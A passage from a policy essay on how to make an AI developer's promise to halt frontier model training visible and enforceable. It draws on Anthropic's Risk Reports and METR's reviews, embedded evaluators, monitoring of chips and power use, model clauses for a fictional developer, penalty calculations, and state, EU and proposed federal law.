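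| Auditors under the White House Accord | The company, which hires them | Depends on their instructions | Depends on their instructions | Depends on their instructions |
| Chip and power records | The data centre's operator | No | Partly | No |

### What the company publishes

A policy and its change log are useful mainly after a halt has begun, when someone has to prove which restart condition applied at the time. They contain no evidence about any model or about whether a pause is under way.

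Outsiders can find evidence of whether a limit is holding in the Risk Reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Each report describes what the models can do, what protections they have and how much risk remains, and explains why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify that risk. It must also mention noteworthy departures from the practices described in the previous report. The reports cover every released model, and internal models that Anthropic has determined pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. At a minimum, that includes any internal model doing large-scale research without human involvement. The policy does not require the reports to include the status of a halt.

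The reports can also come late. Suppose Anthropic starts using a model internally the day after a report's cut-off date. That report may appear 30 days later and the next one six months after that, so almost seven months could pass before a scheduled report covers the model. Anthropic has promised a separate analysis of the riskiest internal models within 30 days, but that period starts when Anthropic determines that a model is significantly riskier than its predecessors, not when staff start using it.

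Even so, Risk Reports contain admissions that outsiders could not have obtained any other way. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) highlights one of them, the eleven-month gap in the biological-weapons filters. Anthropic discovered the gap late and had to raise its past assessment of the danger from known weapons. It deserves credit for disclosing this, but readers of the previous report had relied on a rating that neither they nor Anthropic knew was too favourable.

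Anthropic may redact the public version to obey the law, protect intellectual property, keep dangerous information from the public or preserve privacy, and the policy leaves room for other reasons. It must disclose every redaction and aims to justify each one briefly, so readers can see where something is missing but not whether it matters. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing and training information as examples of what is commercially sensitive, yet those details would show whether a training run had stopped. A drafter should list in advance the facts about a halt that the company may never redact, such as the date, the cause and the work covered.

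### What reviewers of the 2026 reports found

An outside reviewer can read the parts of a Risk Report that are redacted for the public. Version 3.4 requires a full outside review only when the report both covers a model that Anthropic places over the AI research threshold and has significant redactions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust judges whether the redactions are significant. If Anthropic wrongly concludes that a model is below the threshold, it is therefore not required to get the review most likely to catch that mistake.

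The Trust can request a review at any time, but Mowshowitz noted that it had not requested one for the August report and thought it should next time. Williams and Freund wrote that Anthropic would be assessing its own work in the meantime. They accepted that no well-established organisations existed to do the reviews, but pointed out that committing to hire such organisations would help create them.

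Anthropic has gone beyond its minimum by letting METR review parts of both 2026 reports. In the February report, Anthropic had to show that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. The model had saturated most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. METR found that the most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. All 16 could have chosen it while believing the chance was 40%, which is far too high to support a finding of very low risk.

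Five of the 16 at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. In the original version of its review, published in May, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no. METR dropped the objection from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. Outsiders could not have found the error because the correspondence was private.

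METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on its own tests and on the fact that Opus 4.6 had been on public sale for months without credible reports that it was automating research. A model that never leaves the company has no such public record, so outside review is probably weakest for the models that the public knows least about.

Reviews also take time. METR began reviewing the February report on 6 March and published its review on 8 May. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. METR's review of the August report's section on AI research appeared almost four months after the cut-off date for the models it discussed. Anthropic asks its required reviewers to comment within 30 days, which would help, but even that is a long time if work continues during the review.

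Reviewers' rights have improved during the year. For the February report, Anthropic could veto publication entirely. It still could in October, when Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the August report's section on misalignment, but it redacted nothing and their conclusions did not change. By November, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It used that right to report that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

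Anthropic cut nothing when it held a veto but a great deal when it had weaker rights, probably because METR saw much more in the autumn and so had more to leave out. With greater access, METR gave the public a better-informed opinion, but not much more of the evidence behind it.

### People inside the company

Employees would usually be the first to know if a halted run had restarted. Under Version 3.4, Anthropic promises to give an unredacted copy of each Risk Report to at least 200 of them and a lightly redacted copy to all staff with regular clearance. Employees can report suspected breaches anonymously and choose who receives the report, and at least one of the available recipients must be an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board gets quarterly updates on these breach reports. If an investigation confirms a breach that creates a material safety risk,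 Anthropic must promptly tell the board, but telling the public is optional.

Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. That helps, but someone who revealed that a particular run had resumed might still be disclosing confidential information. The company also has to tell everyone when a training job is supposed to be stopped, or an engineer who sees it start won't report it. This is one reason to announce a halt publicly.

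About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedural commitments. The review does not judge whether the decisions were good, so the wording of the stop matters. A reviewer can check whether Larkfield ended all training within 24 hours, as clause 4 requires, but would struggle to check whether Anthropic had delayed development "as needed". A yearly check could also discover a failure to halt many months after it mattered.

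In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed something closer to continuous observation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check that the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training processes as well as finished models. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the plan whether or not other companies followed. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed making such evaluators part of federal law.

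Six METR employees started work at Anthropic in October, with company equipment, desks and internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture.

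*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small, Anthropic can withdraw its access at will, and the two organisations are too close. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant would normally have to step aside from auditing people they had lived with or dated. Anthropic's policy similarly bars anyone who is related to, romantically involved with or living with an Anthropic employee from reviewing its Risk Reports. A drafter should extend that rule to embedded evaluators and publish how many people it disqualifies.

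The bank comparison is also weaker than it sounds, because a bank, unlike an AI company, cannot send its supervisors home. But to make a halt visible, evaluators only need to see the training systems and be free to tell the truth about them. They don't need the power to enforce the halt. If the company cuts off their access, the public still learns something important as long as the evaluators can announce it.

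Cotra argues that the science of judging whether humans could lose control of an AI system is so young that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety claims is premature. Auditors have no settled methods to apply, so evaluators have to rely on judgement, and other researchers need the evidence to check that judgement. An evaluator's word alone is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe. This is a serious problem for deciding whether a model has reached the trigger, as METR's heavily redacted November assessment illustrates. It matters much less for confirming that training has stopped, because an evaluator's word is reasonable evidence of that.

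Evaluators can also work across several companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a month-long pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the danger from AI agents used inside those companies. METR said that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. The companies took part voluntarily, but the pilot shows that rivals will sometimes admit the same outside evaluator.

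The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, may make outside auditors routine. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that under the accord, each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. The accord creates no regulatory requirements. President Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves.

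According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the companies have until 31 December to hire their auditors and until 31 January to put minimum standards for their technical controls in place. The auditors may therefore be hired a month before there is a standard to audit against, and there is no deadline for them to finish. The accord also covers controls in general rather than promises to stop, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company's monitoring works well while the company trains a model that its own policy forbids. Any company with a stopping commitment should instruct its auditor to check whether it is keeping that commitment, and should publish what the auditor finds.

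### What chips and power meters could show

All of these people depend on the company to let them in and show them the right systems. Researchers studying how governments could verify AI treaties have looked for physical evidence that is harder to hide. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) examines ten methods, including satellite imaging, energy monitoring, whistleblowers, data centre inspections and chips that report their own use.

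Power use is the simplest of these to measure, but it can't always show whether a run has stopped. Suppose Larkfield has 100,000 chips that draw 150 megawatts with their cooling, and the halted run was using 40,000 of them. If Larkfield leaves those chips idle, its power use falls by most of the 60 megawatts they were drawing, which the electricity supplier could confirm. But idle chips are expensive, so Larkfield would probably use them to serve customers instead, and its power use would hardly change. A large fall in power use is therefore good evidence that some work has stopped, but steady use is consistent with either a real halt or a fake one.

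Inspectors could learn more from how the chips work together. In a large pretraining run, thousands of chips calculate and exchange results in step, which causes heavy network traffic and regular swings in power use. Serving customers needs much less traffic between distant chips. An inspector could look for this pattern, or have the company disconnect the fastest links between groups of chips and seal them. These checks work less well for post-training by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces huge numbers of answers and learns from their scores. Most of that work is producing answers, so it looks much like serving customers.

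Another approach is to account for every chip. Companies already record which job runs on which chips, but they write those records themselves. Shavit (2023) proposed in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights in their memory. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to prove to inspectors which run produced each fingerprint. Governments would track chip sales so that nobody could secretly stockpile chips.

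Inspectors can miss secret post-training even when they account for most of a company's chips. Suppose Larkfield's full pretraining run would have needed 40,000 chips for 100 days, or 4 million chip-days, and that it stopped halfway. Inspectors can account for 95% of Larkfield's chips, leaving 5,000 unaccounted for. Larkfield would need 400 days to finish pretraining in secret on those 5,000, so the inspectors have effectively confirmed that pretraining has stopped. But in 100 days, the same chips would supply half a million chip-days of post-training for the half-finished model, which could make it considerably more capable. To rule that out, inspectors would need to account for nearly all of Larkfield's computing power, including what it rents from other companies.

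Internal deployment is harder still to detect this way, because a chip looks the same whether it is running the halted model for an employee or a permitted model for a customer. Meter readings also can't show whether a model is dangerous or whether an argument for restarting is sound. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) concluded that states could eventually check compliance through six largely independent layers, from security features in chips to whistleblower programmes, but that many of the technologies had yet to be built or tested under attack. A company that wants outsiders to believe in its halt can act before those technologies are ready by giving an evaluator direct access to its job records to compare with the power data.

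### A public notice of a halt

Larkfield can put these arrangements into one more clause:

> 9. Larkfield will publish the notice in Annex F within three days of any stop and update it every thirty days. The outside reviewer will have continuous access to Larkfield's training job records, power data, and records of who uses each model. The reviewer may state publicly at any time, without Larkfield's approval, whether a stop is in force, whether Larkfield lifted it under clause 6, and whether Larkfield has restricted this access. While no stop is in force, the reviewer will confirm this every month.

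Larkfield publishes a confirmation every month, even when it hasn't halted work. If it published only when it halted, outsiders couldn't tell whether no model had reached the trigger or Larkfield was hiding that one had.

The notice itself should fit on one page and contain no confidential research. One entry needs explaining. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters calculated from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file. By publishing the fingerprint of the last saved weights, Larkfield lets the reviewer confirm later that the resumed run started from the model that stopped. It would not reveal whether Larkfield had trained a copy in the meantime, so the reviewer needs the job records too. Here is the notice that Larkfield might have published in April:

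| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Start of the stop | 14 April, 09:00; all training ended by 21:40 the same day |
| Rule | Clause 3, in the text in force since 2 January |
| Cause | A score of 71% on version 4 of the Annex A tests, where the limit is 60% |
| Model | The model then in training, and any successor |
| Work stopped | Pretraining, post-training, general staff use and the planned release |
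| Work continuing | Safety research by the 14 people in Annex B; sales of earlier models |
| Fingerprint of the last saved weights | The full string, which the reviewer has checked against the file |
| Use of the freed chips | Serving earlier models; the reviewer has the job records |
| Condition for restarting | Clause 6(a) or 6(b); Larkfield has met neither |
| Information withheld | The test questions and the model's size; the reviewer has seen both |
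| Independent confirmation | The reviewer's own statement, on the reviewer's website |
| Next update | 14 May, even if nothing has changed |
| End of the stop | Blank until work resumes; then the date, the route under clause 6, the reviewer's confirmation, and any amendment since the stop began |

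## Making the commitment bind

Clause 9 would let the public see whether Larkfield had stopped, but nothing in the nine clauses forces Larkfield to stop. Its board could delete them at sixty days' notice, and its chief executive could ignore them and put up with the criticism.

A chief executive who did that could have been sincere when the company made the promise. Amodei wrote in November that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He may well mean it, but he gave no test for deciding when Anthropic should believe differently, and that promise includes no penalty if the company carries on anyway.

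### Why a sincere promise can fail

Suppose that in January Larkfield expects a halt to cost $150 million and sees a 20% chance of needing one this year. Promising to halt then has an expected cost of $30 million. The promise also makes it easier to recruit researchers and talk to regulators, which Larkfield values at $50 million, so it is worth making, and Larkfield fully intends to keep it. In April the model scores 71%. A halt would now cost the full $150 million, and Larkfield has already had most of the benefits. The managers who wanted the promise in January now want to be rid of it, though they are no greedier than they were.

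Economists call this time inconsistency. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, illustrates it with a flood plain. A government does not want anyone to build there, so it announces it will not pay for flood defences. But people know that a sensible government will protect the houses once they are standing, so they build. The government makes the best decision each time and still ends up worse off than if it had been unable to change its mind.

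Larkfield's customers and investors can reason the same way. If they expect the company to find a way around its limit, customers will order the next model in advance and investors will pay for the chips to train it. Stopping then costs more than if they had believed the promise.

Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain by giving up the freedom to change their minds. In one of his examples, a kidnapper wants to release his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim would gladly promise to keep quiet, but the kidnapper has no reason to believe him. If the victim has a guilty secret, both are better off if he confesses it, because the kidnapper then has a way to punish him for talking. Schelling saw the same advantage in a company's exposure to lawsuits, writing that "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise".

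*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies this theory to a government that wants to convince its rivals it will not use powerful AI to destroy them. The government can tie its hands, which means ensuring it will suffer a penalty if it breaks its promise, or it can give a "foreclosure guarantee", which makes the promise difficult or impossible to break. Two of the problems the paper identifies also apply to companies. First, a penalty that looks large today may look trivial once AI has made its owner much richer. Second, the people in charge can leave or change their minds, so even good evidence of their present intentions may be weak evidence of what the company will do in three years.

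### How large the penalty has to be

A company that cares only about money will keep its promise if

p × F > G

where p is the chance that somebody catches and penalises it, F is the penalty, and G is what it gains by carrying on.

California's SB 53 caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation. OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web, or about $109 million a day. At that rate, it would take in enough to pay the maximum fine for one violation in about 13 minutes.

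Revenue overstates what a company gains by carrying on, because a company that halts one model can keep selling the others. Suppose a halt would cost a company of that size only 2% of a quarter's revenue, or $200 million. If the company were certain to be caught, California would have to prove 200 separate violations before halting became cheaper than carrying on. If the chance of being caught were 50%, it would have to prove 400. A court would probably not find hundreds of violations in a single resumed training run, though it is unclear how many it would find.

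The formula also shows that outside access lowers the penalty needed. Larkfield gains $150 million by carrying on. If its reviewer has continuous access and would catch a breach 90% of the time, a penalty of $167 million is enough. If outsiders would catch a breach only 20% of the time, the penalty has to be $750 million. Giving the reviewer access is much cheaper for Larkfield than putting up the extra $583 million.

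Damage to a developer's reputation adds to the penalty, though nobody can say by how much. Patell and Guest point out that it works only if an audience wants to punish the breach, and they doubt that American voters would punish a broken promise to a foreign adversary that seemed to benefit the United States. A developer's customers may be just as forgiving if the breach gets them a better model. A fine also comes out of the company's accounts, while a chief executive with a large shareholding may gain personally from continuing the work. A drafter can reduce this incentive with a term that cancels some of the executives' deferred pay if the company breaks its limit.

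Sometimes no penalty is large enough. If Larkfield's managers believe that the next model will let them dominate the industry, G may exceed everything the company owns. In that case, only commitments that take the decision away from the managers still work.

### Who can undo the promise

The table lists the main ways to bind a developer, roughly in order of how hard it is for the company to escape.

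| Way of binding | Who can undo it | Can it compel a halt? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive's promise | The executive | No |
| Board approval | The board | Only while the board wants one |
| Consent of an independent trust | The trust, or whoever can amend its powers | Yes, if the trust has a veto over restarting |
| Contract | The company and the other party together | Only if the other party insists |
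| Insurance | The company or the insurer, usually at renewal | No, but it can make carrying on expensive |
| Deposit that the company forfeits | Nobody at the company while the agreement runs | No, but it can make carrying on very expensive |
| SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | State legislators, but the company can rewrite the framework they enforce | Only a halt that the framework promises |
| EU AI Act | EU legislators | The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model within the EU |
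| Government order | The government, or a court | Yes |

Anthropic's chief executive cannot change the RSP without board approval, but this requirement offers little protection if the board shares the chief executive's view. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law allows its directors to weigh the public good against shareholders' returns and order an expensive halt. However, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue the directors for neglecting the public benefit.

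The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to be more independent. According to Fortune's account of the share filing of 26 October 2026, its trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, and the Trust elects a majority of the board. A holding company owned by the seven co-founders has a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The founders lose that control after 90 days with fewer than three of them in the holding company. The Trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended.

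This arrangement prevents outside shareholders who lose money during a halt from voting to end it, but it does little to make the founders begin one. The Trust can choose directors who take the limit seriously, but electing directors is a slow way to respond when a training run restarts. Anthropic only has to consult the Trust before amending the RSP, so it could easily strengthen the commitment by requiring the Trust's consent to loosen any limit or lift any stop.

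### Promises to somebody who can sue

A published policy is not normally a contract with its readers. To make a promise to stop work enforceable, the developer has to make it to a specific party, and most of the obvious candidates would rather the work continued. Customers want the next model and investors want the revenue, so either group could agree to waive the promise just when it matters. A better choice is a party that would lose something if the work continued, or at least gain nothing, such as a charity or a university that supplies safety research.

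A data centre owner could also help enforce the commitment. If Larkfield rents its chips, its contract could require the owner to withhold the capacity reserved for the halted run until the outside reviewer confirms that Larkfield has met clause 6. This is closer to blocking the run than to fining Larkfield for resuming it. Larkfield would have to keep paying rent during the halt, because otherwise the owner would have a financial reason to let the work resume. The contract also wouldn't cover chips that Larkfield owns or rents elsewhere.

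Insurers are more promising in one respect, since they lose money when something goes wrong. An insurer could refuse to cover harm from a model that Larkfield trained in breach of its own limit, and it would have a reason to check for breaches. But insurers cap what they pay. An insurer with a $500 million cap pays the same whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $1 trillion, so it has no extra financial reason to prevent the larger one, and stopping commitments exist mainly to prevent disasters of that size.

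Insurance also depends on developers being liable. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as wanting companies to remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. Mowshowitz agrees but thinks liability alone is not enough, because the incentives are misaligned. A company cannot pay for damage far beyond its own value, so the threat of a lawsuit stops growing beyond that point.

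A financial forfeit is simpler. The developer deposits money with an independent agent and loses it if it breaks the promise. Companies already accept milder versions. The Italian energy company Enel sold bonds whose interest rate would rise by a quarter of a percentage point if it missed an emissions target. When it missed the target for 2023, investors received the higher rate without anyone having to persuade Enel's board. A developer would need a far larger penalty than Enel's. The forfeit also needs careful legal drafting, because courts in many common-law countries will not enforce a payment whose only purpose is to punish a breach of contract.

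### What existing law compels

Under SB 53, developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it if they have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The framework must explain how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, but the law does not set a level of danger at which work has to stop. The Attorney General can therefore seek a fine against a company for continuing work only if the company's framework promised a halt.

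The company can also rewrite the framework. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. Larkfield could apparently drop its limit on 14 April, resume training the next day, and tell the public in mid-May. California could close most of this gap by requiring advance notice, as clause 8 does, and keeping the old text in force for any model already in testing.

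Williams and Freund note that Anthropic publishes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations. An outsider therefore has to check which document contains a promise before assuming that the Attorney General can enforce it.

SB 53 is more useful against concealment. It forbids a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following its framework, except for honest and reasonable mistakes. A company that secretly restarts a run and then denies doing so is in more legal trouble than one that openly rewrites its policy. The fine is tiny, but the law still gives companies some reason to abandon a commitment openly rather than secretly.

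New York's legislature originally went further, passing a RAISE Act in June 2025 that would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. The final law allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei accurately describes both states' laws as transparency legislation, since they require a company to say what it will do but let the company decide what that is.

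The European Union comes closest to compelling a halt. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories promise to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise they must first take appropriate measures, which may include holding the model back or withdrawing it. Each company defines acceptable risk in its own framework, but it must send any changes to the EU's AI Office, which can question them. The company therefore has less freedom to rewrite its promise than it would in California.

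The Act itself backs up the code. Since August 2026, it has allowed the European Commission to demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU, and to fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company taking in $10 billion a quarter, 3% is $1.2 billion. Even with a 50% chance of being caught, the expected penalty is $600 million, or about five and a half days of revenue. That outweighs the $200 million gain in the earlier example, but it would not outweigh a gain of $1 billion. Withdrawing a model from the EU market also would not stop the developer from training elsewhere, such as in Texas.

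### The halt the US government ordered

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July, 19 days later. Anthropic could not have ended this halt to deployment by amending a document.

Customers could see that the models were gone, but it was much harder to see why. Export controls let the government restrict technology on grounds of national security and foreign policy, and Congress did not write them to test whether a model is safe. In a letter released by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, members of both parties asked the Department to explain by 26 June what "standards, criteria, and evidentiary thresholds" it had applied and how it would apply them in future. If members of Congress had to ask, other developers can hardly have known what would lead to another order.

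Without a published restart condition, outsiders also cannot tell whether the models returned because Anthropic fixed a problem, because the Department decided there had never been one, or because the two sides reached a bargain. The order had the force that Anthropic's old pause commitment largely lacked, but not its published trigger. If a government wants developers to prepare for a halt, it has to tell them what would cause one.

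### What Congress might add

Several groups have concluded that companies' promises are not enough. In September, a coalition including the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) urged the Senate to let the government, rather than the companies, set binding standards, partly because neither the public nor lawmakers could tell whether companies were following their own commitments.

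*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on frontier AI that existed by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The table adds two narrower proposals, and none of the five is law.

| Proposal | What the government could stop | Main limitation |
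|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Models it finds dangerous | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | The release of any advanced model it has not approved | Approval applies to release, which comes after training and often after internal use |
| SAFE AI Act | Release or internal deployment, and growth in capabilities that exceeds set bounds | Most measures start after 18 months |
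| "Kill switch" bill | A model, in certain emergencies | Emergencies only |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Models that threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | A high threshold for blocking |

The FRONTIER Act changed a good deal during the year. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* explains that the version Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July would have let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders suspending a model, even one used only inside the company. It would also have stopped states from passing new laws on some of the same subjects. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) adds that the July bill required an annual independent audit of compliance. Such an audit is only as useful as the commitments it checks, so without federal standards, a company with a vague framework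 could pass easily.

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, has the strictest default of the three because a company cannot release a model without approval. The developer therefore bears the burden of an inconclusive test. But the approval rule does not cover internal use, where automated AI research takes place.

The SAFE AI Act covers that gap. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before both internal and external deployment. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department, could require developers to set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest bill, and it is the only one with sponsors from both parties. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety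 Legislation* (2026) also promises civil penalties. The sponsors could use the formula above to set them, and a percentage of revenue would keep up with a growing company much better than a fixed sum.

If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, most of it would not apply until July 2028, but the emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately. For a year and a half, the government could halt models before it had finished writing the standards for when to do so. That would be an improvement on using export controls, but it could repeat the confusion of June. Congress could avoid this by requiring the government to state, within a few days of every emergency order, why it halted the model and what would allow the model to restart.

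The narrower bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A working switch is worth having under any of these laws, because an order to stop is useless if the company can't obey it quickly.

Anthropic's own proposals have changed over time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared AI models to aircraft and wanted the government to be able to block or reverse their deployment. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that a spokesperson defended the bill as containing "sensible policies". Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, thought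 it weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make preventing a dangerous release legally harder than it already was. By the end of November, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block internal training and deployment as well, under a well-defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". It would be reasonable to judge the company by the version it lobbies for.

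### A waiting period fixed by law

Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period to slow the loop in which each model speeds up the creation of the next. After finishing a model with significantly greater capabilities, a developer could not use it to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version.

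This rule avoids many of the drafting problems described in earlier sections. The wait begins when training ends, the forbidden use is fairly specific, and everyone knows the earliest date the wait can end. Nobody has to prove that the model is dangerous, so a company is spared the embarrassment of admitting that it is. The meaning of "significantly greater" is still open to some dispute, and a developer might release many small improvements to stay below that threshold. The rule would also be hard to enforce without inspectors inside the company, because the forbidden use takes place there.

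A wait of 60 to 90 days would have a modest effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. This generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, explain that the delay would be short because researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Both estimates are very uncertain, and their rough agreement adds little evidence because both come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress.

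A delay of a few months could still be useful if testers used it, since they often complain of having too little time. But unless the agency stepped in, the wait would end on schedule even if their results were alarming or had not arrived. A stronger rule would automatically extend the wait until outside testers had published their findings. That would turn the waiting period into a stopping commitment with a short minimum length.

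Lifland prefers to limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research. He doubts that anyone can decide whether to block a particular model without making contested judgement calls, because the science of risk assessment is so immature. He would still give the government the power to block models, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interests against their own.

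### Binding a company to a mistake

All of this assumes that the limit is worth keeping, because making a badly designed limit hard to escape makes the damage worse. Anthropic said it stopped specifying protections for levels far beyond its current models because doing so was "overly rigid". RSP 1.0's self-replication threshold may have been a mistake of this kind. If a company had attached a billion-dollar forfeit to that threshold, it would have had to halt for a danger its own researchers no longer believed in.

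Lawmakers have the same problem with less information. Amodei argues that rules written in 2023 or 2024 might have imposed pointless paperwork while missing the real sources of risk, because nobody yet knew how the dangers would appear. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) worries that a general pause would be a blunder if development later resumed in a worse position. He thinks nobody has yet worked out what deliberately pacing AI would mean in practice, but warns that if no one develops a workable mechanism now, policymakers will eventually resort to a flawed one.

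Kydland and Prescott showed the advantage of a good rule over discretion but said much less about bad rules, so their argument leaves this objection unanswered. A common compromise in monetary policy is to choose the decision-maker carefully instead of fixing the decision in advance. Kenneth Rogoff showed in 1985 that a government tempted to allow inflation can do better by handing interest rates to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. The banker can still respond to surprises but does not share the temptation. An outside reviewer who loses nothing from a halt could do a similar job for Larkfield. The reviewer could correct a faulty test in days, but the arrangement would work only if Larkfield could not replace a reviewer who refused a change.

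Another way to limit the damage is a sunset date, on which a rule expires unless someone renews it. This suits a law when lawmakers expect to know more in three years. It is risky for a stopping commitment, because the company can escape the commitment just by waiting. If few people remember the date, the lapse is also especially likely to go unnoticed. It is safer to apply the date only to the commitment's details, and to keep the old details in force until someone approves new ones. The date must also not end a stop that has already begun.

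With these changes, the objection is much weaker for halts of a few weeks or months. A false alarm loses Larkfield money, but it can resume once the reviewer confirms the error. If Larkfield mistakenly carries on with a model that can guide someone through making a biological weapon, it may not be able to undo the harm. The objection remains strong for halts that could last years, because the costs are much larger and nobody can foresee the circumstances. A company should probably attach its heaviest penalties to the first few months of a halt, which it can realistically promise to observe, and agree to decide on any longer halt together with someone outside the company.

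Larkfield's last binding clause follows this approach:

> 10. Larkfield will keep 5% of its annual revenue on deposit with an independent agent. If the outside reviewer finds that Larkfield did work forbidden by a stop during the stop's first six months, the agent will pay the deposit to the pandemic-preparedness charity named in Annex G, unless an arbitrator overturns the finding within thirty days. After six months, Larkfield may end a stop outside clause 6 only with the public consent of a trustee who owns no shares in the company. The numbers in clauses 2 and 3 come up for review every two years and stay in force until the outside reviewer accepts new ones. Changing this clause or replacing the outside reviewer requires the trustee's consent.

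If Larkfield takes in $4 billion a year, the deposit is $200 million. With a 90% chance of being caught, breaking the promise costs it $180 million on average, which is more than the $150 million it would gain. The deposit grows with revenue, so Larkfield does not outgrow the penalty as it would a fixed fine. The deposit can earn interest for Larkfield, and the company loses it only if it breaks its promise. A forfeited deposit goes to the charity because the reviewer must not profit from finding a breach.

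The margin is deliberately narrow because a company is more likely to sign a clause it can afford, but this means the clause would fail if carrying on became worth $300 million. Larkfield should recalculate the deposit whenever it prepares to train a much larger model, while the figure is still an estimate and no one is waiting to restart a run.

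## Allowing for competitors

How much Larkfield gains by breaking a stop depends largely on whether its competitors have stopped too. If they have, it can wait without losing much ground. If they are still training, it loses customers and staff every month it waits, and its managers have a better case for dropping the promise. Some competitors might see a public halt as a chance to stop safely themselves, while others might use it to get ahead.

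### Two games between two developers

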